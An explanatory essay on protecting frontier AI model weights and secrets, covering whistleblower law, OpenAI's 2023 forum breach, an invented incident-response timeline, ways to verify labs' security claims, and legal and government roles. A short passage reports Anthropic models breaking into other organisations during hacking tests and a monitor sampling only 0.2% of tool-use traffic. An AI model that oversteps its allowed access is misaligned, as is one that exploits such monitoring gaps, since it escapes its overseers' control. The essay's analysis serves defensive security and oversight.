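Secrecy can also make AI less safe. *On closed-door AI safety research* argues that when companies keep safety research to themselves, teams repeat each other's work and competitors build more capable models without the best safety methods. A developer can reduce these problems by publishing its safety methods and keeping its training methods secret, though some safety research also reveals training methods.

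### Secrecy and reports of danger

An employee who finds that a model is dangerous, or that the company has misled the public about it, may have to reveal confidential information to prove this. The public may never learn of the danger if the company treats every such disclosure as a betrayal, but employees who could publish anything they found worrying might expose secrets that a foreign state wants.

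California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, deals with this by protecting reports to particular people. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone in charge at the company. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel, update them monthly on the investigation and inform the company's directors every quarter. The law exempts employees' reports to the authorities from public records requests, so a foreign intelligence service can't obtain them that way.

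The protection covers only employees whose job involves the risk of serious safety incidents, and only dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It excludes contractors, although many of them test models for dangerous behaviour. LawAI points out in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that the maximum fine for violating California's whistleblower protections, $10,000, is trivial for companies this large. An employee can also sue for damages, which may deter a company more.

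The law's definition of danger may not cover every warning from a security engineer who fears that a state could steal a model. Her warning may qualify for protection if the stolen model could help make a biological weapon. It probably won't if she fears that human hackers would use the model to attack a power grid, because the law covers cyberattacks only when a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. She has a better chance of protection if the company isn't following its own published security practices. Large developers must describe how they protect unreleased weights and then do what they describe, and an older California law protects any employee who reports a violation of the law to the government.

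Neither law lists newspapers among the places where an employee may report a concern. This protects secrets, but it leaves an employee with little legal protection for going to the press if officials ignore the warning. On balance, a developer has good security reasons to go further than the law and cover contractors too, since people who trust an internal channel have less reason to go outside it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list whistleblower protection as a security measure at level 2.

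### OpenAI's 2023 forum intrusion

In 2023 an outsider broke into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and took details about the design of its technology. The intruder did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. Executives told employees and the board that April, but the public learned of it only from the New York Times in July 2024. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that OpenAI had not announced the breach because the thief had taken no information about customers or partners.

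OpenAI didn't inform law enforcement either, because its executives believed the hacker had no connection to a foreign government. Some employees worried that a state could get in the same way and asked whether the company took the threat seriously enough. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher there, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and gave it to some board members after the intrusion. He later said OpenAI had fired him after he raised his security concerns with the board. The company denied that this was the reason and disputed his description of its security.

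In November 2026 NDTV reported that the stolen details concerned GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. OpenAI said the hacker had seen only Slack channels open to the whole company. That limits the damage only if staff kept secrets out of those channels.

OpenAI had a reasonable case for not telling the public, since customers had nothing to protect themselves against. Its case for not telling the FBI was much weaker, because the FBI might have recognised the hacker's methods or servers from other cases.

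### The response, hour by hour

Suppose malware copies an access token from an engineer's laptop. The token lets its holder read 40 code repositories but not change them. The times in this invented case run from the first alarm.

| Time | Step | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Detect | Sees that the engineer's account copied 12 repositories overnight, and learns that she was asleep |
| 20 minutes | Contain | Revokes the token, ends her other sessions and takes the laptop off the network |
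| 1 hour | Preserve evidence | Copies the laptop's memory and disk, and stops the automatic deletion of logs |
| 4 hours | Replace keys | Finds three keys in the copied code and replaces them |
| Day 2 | Decide what was taken | Lists everything the token opened, including a training method for the next model |
| Day 3 | Tell government and customers | Gives the FBI the evidence and tells customers whether the theft affects them |
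| Weeks 2 to 8 | Change the design | Removes keys from code, shortens the life of tokens and moves training code to a restricted repository |

The company should revoke the token immediately and then look for other ways the intruder could get in. Revoking it alerts him, and if he has a second way in, he may start using it more carefully. Investigators sometimes prefer to watch an intruder for a while for this reason, but this token gives access to training code, and he could steal another secret every hour they wait.

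The team copies the laptop's memory before switching it off, because some malware exists only in memory and disappears when the power goes off. The team discusses the case by phone or on a separate chat service, since someone with an employee's access may be reading the company's messages.

The company replaces all three keys without waiting for proof that the intruder used them, as OpenAI did with its signing certificate after the axios attack. It also has to check what each key was used to access between the theft and the replacement.

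The company should assume the intruder took everything he could have read during any period for which it has no logs. If the malware arrived 45 days ago and the logs go back only 30, the company can't rule out theft during the first 15 days. It should also compare its findings with what the intruder claims. In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral Systems said it had reached Slack channels where Anthropic's staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic told Reuters that the data included business contacts and basic account records. Both may be true, but they give very different impressions of the damage.

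The FBI doesn't need a complete account, so the company could call on the first day and send the evidence later. Customers need to know what to do, such as replace a password. If the malware came from a public software package, other companies that use the package need a warning immediately.

### If the weights may have gone

Suppose one of the three keys opens the storage that holds a finished model's weights, and the thief starts using it when the first alarm goes off. On the timetable above, that key works for another four hours. At 1 gigabit a second, the thief can copy a one-terabyte model in 2.2 hours.

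When an account is stolen, the company has to ask within minutes whether the thief could use it to reach the model weights. If it can't rule that out, it should cut the storage holding the weights off from outside networks before it looks for keys or confirms that the weights are being stolen. This may interrupt service to customers. Suppose the interruption costs $5 million and the theft of the weights would do $1 billion of harm. Cutting the connection is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.5% chance of preventing the theft. The engineer on duty needs advance permission to cut the connection, because the thief could finish copying the weights while colleagues try to reach an executive.

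If the thief has copied an encrypted file but not the key, the company can re-encrypt its own copies with a new key and destroy every copy of the old key, so that nobody can later steal the old key and decrypt the stolen file.

Network records can show how much data an intruder took. If 80 gigabytes left the network, the intruder has about 8% of a one-terabyte model, or most of a copy compressed to 100 gigabytes. If the records are missing, the company should plan as if the intruder has the whole model. A company that assumes all its code was stolen can replace any keys in it, but it can't revoke a stolen model that someone else may be running.

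If a developer knows or suspects that its model weights have been stolen, it should call the government the same day. Intelligence agencies may be able to find out who has the weights and whether anyone is running the model, which the company can't do alone. California's incident-reporting duty covers the theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury, so the company may not be legally required to report it.

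If the stolen model is good at finding software flaws, the company can give the makers of widely used software early access to it, so they can fix some of those flaws before the thief finds them. The company should also delay putting its next model in the same storage until an outside team has tried the thief's route and failed to get in.

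## Checking whether a developer is as secure as it says

After a breach, an outside team can test the repairs by retrying the thief's route. But customers and governments need to judge a developer's security before anything is stolen, and they usually have to do so from outside. A developer that published its defences in full would help attackers. Secrecy can also hide weak defences, so outsiders can't tell why a developer has redacted a paragraph.

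### Published frameworks and risk reports

A published framework shows what a company has promised and which attackers it has left out, but the company can change its promises. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to commit to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. The company replaced that policy in February 2026. It promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to list the changes, so outsiders can at least see when a commitment gets weaker.

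Risk reports describe defences that already exist. Anthropic promises to publish one every three to six months, and says it will disclose every redaction and try to explain each one briefly. The reports contain little about theft. In the February 2026 report, about two of more than 100 pages cover the security of model weights, immediately after a fully redacted appendix. In its August report, Anthropic lists ten controls but withholds caveats about six of them. Readers can learn which defences Anthropic has, but not whether they would prevent theft.

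At least 200 Anthropic employees can read the final reports without redactions, and they can report a breach of the policy anonymously. This makes a deliberate lie harder to keep up, but it doesn't expose gaps that nobody at the company has noticed. The February report, for example, overlooked the human-feedback platforms that tens of thousands of contractors were using.

### Audits and outside reviews

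An auditor can examine settings, records and staff that the public never sees, but the result depends on what the auditor set out to check. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures. Under the policy, this review won't assess "substantive outcomes", so Anthropic could pass by publishing its reports on time, even if its network were badly protected. Common security certificates have a similar limit. An ISO 27001 certificate, for instance, confirms that a company has a working system for managing security risks, but doesn't confirm that the company could stop a foreign intelligence service.

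Anthropic's policy also provides for a deeper external review. Reviewers would receive an almost complete risk report, publish their disagreements and judge whether the redactions were reasonable. Neither the reviewing organisation nor its reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic. But the company has to commission this review only if both the report covers a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can request a review at other times. thezvi noted that the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

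The policy calls for reviewers who know how to test models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, but not for experience in protecting networks or data centres. Someone who is very good at reviewing a model might therefore be the wrong person to check how well the company protects it.

Outside reviewers sometimes criticise the company that gave them access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. That is a good sign of METR's independence, but the review covered the automation of research, not the theft of model weights.

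A developer that chooses its own auditor can pick a lenient one. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for governments, calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. The same idea would work for security auditors.

### Simulated attacks

Hired testers who break in prove that a route exists, but testers who fail prove much less. If each independent attempt had a 26% chance of success, a team would still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time, because 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. To rule out a 5% chance of success per attempt with the same confidence, the team would have to fail 59 times in a row. In practice it would need more failures, because the same people bring the same blind spots to each attempt.

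The rules of a security test matter as much as its result. Testers normally aren't allowed to bribe an engineer, threaten her family, or take a job at the company and wait a year for a promotion. They may also be barred from attacking the developer's suppliers. Hacktron's researchers got into OpenAI's code through a forum that the company's bug bounty programme excluded. An assessor should ask what the testers were not allowed to do, how long they had and how much they already knew about the system.

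A developer can publish some results of its security tests without helping attackers. It could report the number of serious findings, how long each took to fix and the result of a retest, while keeping the methods secret. Anthropic wants the law to require regular tests covering model weights, algorithmic secrets, training systems and insider threats. Under its proposal, developers would tell a government agency which categories of problem the testers found and how far repairs had progressed. The agency would learn more from the full findings, but attackers could then try to steal the list of weaknesses from the agency.

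A government team could test a developer's defences more thoroughly than most private testers, because it may know of zero-days and spying methods that have never become public. Anthropic supports piloting such tests, run by or with government agencies. The public would probably learn only whether the developer passed, and would have to trust the agency's judgement.

### Incident records

A company's record of past incidents shows only what it noticed and chose to disclose, so an empty record may mean that nobody got in or that nobody was looking. The Washington Times (2024) relayed a second-hand account of a security official at an AI laboratory who wasn't worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the laboratory's work. That reasoning is mistaken because a spy agency has good reason to use a stolen model privately, and a company that stole a training method wouldn't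 need to release a recognisable copy of the laboratory's model.

Anthropic's hacking tests are a more recent example. thezvi points out that the company discovered its models' three break-ins at other organisations only through a large review of past tests, which it began after the events at OpenAI. Rep. Casar's office (2026) complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic had not fully answered whether it could now say these were the only break-ins, or which models and dates its review of 141,006 test runs covered. These questions matter because a review can find only the incidents in the records it searches.

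A company that monitors only a small share of activity could have a clean record for years, even if harmful sessions occurred. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's monitor checks 0.2% of some internal traffic in which models use tools. If it picks requests independently, a harmful session of 50 requests has about a 10% chance of having at least one checked.

It also helps to know who discovered an incident, because one that the developer detects itself is better evidence of its security than a year with no known incidents. Outsiders told Anthropic about the contractors' stolen API key, Google about Linwei Ding's company, and OpenAI about the flaw in its forum, but OpenAI's own search team found the recording device in its conference room.

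### The assessment reported in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3, the middle of RAND's five levels. The newspaper cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters, in a story carried by Daily Sabah, said that it could not verify the report and that neither company had immediately responded to it.

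Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House National Security Council and has researched how the two companies protect themselves, spoke on the record. According to Gupta, she said the two were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considered well below what it takes to stop a state as capable as China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who had led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the labs could do much more and "should frankly be required to".

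Anthropic answered that the problem needed continued cooperation between companies and governments, and that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights, but that investment doesn't show which attackers its defences can stop.

The claim that Anthropic is below SL4 is well supported, since the company admitted in August that it could not stop state hackers who use several new zero-days. There is less evidence that it falls short of SL3. Rosen's statement supports that claim, but she may have relied on the same assessments as the unnamed sources. There is less public evidence for either claim about OpenAI, because it has published less about how it protects its weights.

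If the rating is right, a North Korean operation and a Chinese one would have very different chances of success. Most North Korean attempts probably fall within OC3, which a company fully at SL3 should be able to stop, including a fake applicant who gets hired and acts alone. A company just below SL3 might stop him too, depending on what it lacks. He may still fail if the company has no decoy systems, but if he can approve his own request to copy the weights, the other controls may not matter much. An outsider can't tell which case applies from a single rating for the whole company.

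SL3 was not designed to stop a leading intelligence agency, so it can't be relied on to stop a well-resourced Chinese operation. Such an operation might still fail, because SL3 controls slow intruders down and give defenders a chance to notice them. The rating covers only model weights, not algorithmic secrets.

Rosen, now research director at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, also said that reaching a higher level of security would slow model refinement and have a real economic cost, according to udn's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*.

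### Whether Anthropic broke its own commitment

A dispute from November 2025 shows how to test a security promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025) starts from the policy's text, in which Anthropic promised that models under its ASL-3 standard would be "highly protected" against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams.

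Claude runs in data centres belonging to Amazon and Google, and Anthropic had just announced that Microsoft would host it too. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered the theft of Claude's weights, the company's espionage team would have almost unlimited physical access to machines holding them. The team could alter access records or redirect a new copy of the model to another machine. Since it is extremely hard to protect a computer from someone who can open it, he concluded that the team could extract the weights and that Anthropic therefore wasn't meeting its commitment.

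He thought a theft was unlikely. He put the chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team at about 50%, and the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. He objected that Anthropic had promised something it wasn't doing, but he didn't call its choice reckless.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss particular partners. In a later message he pointed to the May 2025 change, which had removed "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers the standard covered. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, agreed that Habryka's scenario was out of scope. He doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners.

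The argument then turned to the word "insider", whose meaning affects what Anthropic had promised. Anthropic's policy defined a sophisticated insider as one who has, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. Habryka thought an insider had to work for Anthropic. Karnofsky cited a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that he thought supported a wider meaning. He later explained that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and said he wasn't sure why the policy referred to systems instead.

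| Who counts as a sophisticated insider | Cloud staff left out of the promise | Whom Anthropic must still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own staff with access | None | Any cloud company's espionage team, even with an executive's help |
| Anyone with authorised access to the weights | The few who have that authorisation | Everyone else at the cloud company, including people who can touch the machines |
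| Anyone with access to systems that process the weights | Most of those able to attempt the theft | Hardly anyone at the cloud company |

Habryka estimated that the widest reading of the policy would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, while its readers would expect 50 to 100. Karnofsky didn't think thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access.

Habryka has the better case on the wording. The policy named corporate espionage teams and "internal employees" as separate groups, and few readers would guess that a Google executive counted as an Anthropic insider. But even if the promise covers cloud staff, it isn't necessarily broken. Under the first two readings, someone also has to show that those staff could get the weights out.

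Because customers can use Claude in many regions, Habryka inferred that ordinary data centres held its weights. He also took an Anthropic paper on protecting models during use as a sign that the company's data centres didn't yet follow all of the paper's advice. Both inferences are reasonable, but he hadn't inspected any of the machines. Clinton, who knew the systems, gave an assurance that outsiders couldn't check. Karnofsky believed that Anthropic was well protected against cloud staff without authorised access, but said he didn't know all the details.

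An assessor could learn more by asking a cloud company's own security team, with everyone's consent, to try to extract a dummy model from a working machine. A successful attempt would settle whether the company's staff could steal a model, though a failed one would leave the question open. The question still matters now that the old policy is gone, because Anthropic was still saying in August 2026 that its protections covered corporate spies. Habryka suggested that Anthropic openly exempt the major cloud companies or at least define "insider", and Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording.

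### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the equipment it runs on. A voluntary code of practice explains one way to comply. Developers that sign it must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including outsiders without state backing and insiders. They must also report a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, within five days.

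Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from frontier AI developers and fine them for false or incomplete answers. These requests can uncover unpublished test results, but they work best when officials already know which documents to ask for.

California's SB 53 holds large developers to what they publish about protecting unreleased model weights. The state can act against a company that misdescribes its security, but a company with modest defences can comply by describing them accurately. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published safety frameworks and on incident reports, which developers must file within 72 hours. Neither law requires a developer to reach a particular RAND security level.

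In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that US law should require developers to report any theft of a covered model's weights within 15 days of discovering it. California requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. Developers would also certify every year that they had followed their own frameworks, and would face penalties for misrepresenting this. The reporting requirement would improve on California's, although 15 days is a long time if someone is already running the stolen model.

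The White House accord that Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed in September 2026 provides for internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, so a company could ignore an auditor's criticism without breaking the law.

### How large a part government should play

The most practical argument for a larger government role is that intelligence agencies can warn developers about state operations that never became public. Rosen wants the government to give developers classified threat assessments and specialist help. Anthropic had similarly urged the government in March 2025 to work with industry to "substantially enhance security protocols" at the laboratories, according to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*.

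Classified help has drawbacks. Only people with a security clearance can read the material, and many AI researchers are foreign citizens who would struggle to get one. A security chief might have to order an expensive change without telling the engineers why. The agencies would also learn a great deal about the developers' weaknesses, and hackers have recently broken into systems used by the CIA and the FBI. An agency that tests several developers should therefore store its findings on each one separately and delete what it no longer needs.

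A company that accepts stricter security alone falls behind its competitors. Mandatory standards remove that disadvantage within one country, but they don't bind developers abroad. President Trump has rejected calls to slow AI down because he believes China would pull ahead. That objection is weaker against security rules than against a general pause, since a country also loses its lead if China steals its models.

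Critics also question the motives of companies that ask for rules. Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, argued that calls for stricter safety could let the leading laboratories protect their lead by setting standards for everyone else, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Experts quoted in the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) thought the companies were trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Anthropic's proposal would partly avoid the problem Gomez describes, because it covers only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

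Google has preferred "market-driven" security standards, which companies can update faster than a legislature can. But much of the harm from stolen weights would fall on people who aren't the developer's customers, so the market alone gives a company too little reason to prevent it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues favour giving the government more information and expertise without creating a new regulator that a few companies could use to gain power.

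One contributor to the LessWrong discussion argued that poor security might be useful. A company that expects rivals to steal its model has less reason to spend $100 billion training one, and other governments could use stolen weights to check whether a secret model threatened them. The contributor admitted that this would be a terrible way to audit anyone. It would also give the model to the most skilled thief, who might want to do more than inspect it.

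On balance, requiring developers to undergo independent tests and report thefts is easier to justify than requiring a fixed list of controls. Testers can adapt to new kinds of attack that an outdated list would miss. The law would still have to set a minimum result, because otherwise a developer could fail the tests every year and still comply by reporting the failure.

Two proposals before the US Congress in September 2026 focused on testing models rather than developers' security. InfoCom reports that the FRONTIER Act would require laboratories to submit new models to independent evaluators, and that a Senate bill in preparation would let the commerce secretary test models before release. Such tests could show that a model is dangerous enough to need SL4 protection, but not whether its developer provides that protection.

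### Questions for an assessor

An assessor with limited time could start with these questions.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Which attackers does the developer promise to stop? | The current framework, earlier versions, and a definition of "insider" that says whether it includes cloud and contract staff |
| Who can reach a usable copy of the weights today? | A dated list of people, programs and AI agents, including those at cloud companies, which the assessor compares with system records |
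| What happened when skilled people tried to steal them? | Test reports that give the time, budget and forbidden methods, plus the result of a second attempt after repairs |
| Would the company notice a theft in time to stop it? | A surprise test in which someone copies a dummy model, with the time until the first alarm and until staff cut the connection |
| How did it learn of past incidents? | A log showing when each began, when the company found out and who raised the alarm |
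| What has it kept secret, and who has checked it? | A list of redactions and a signed opinion from an independent security specialist who read the full text |
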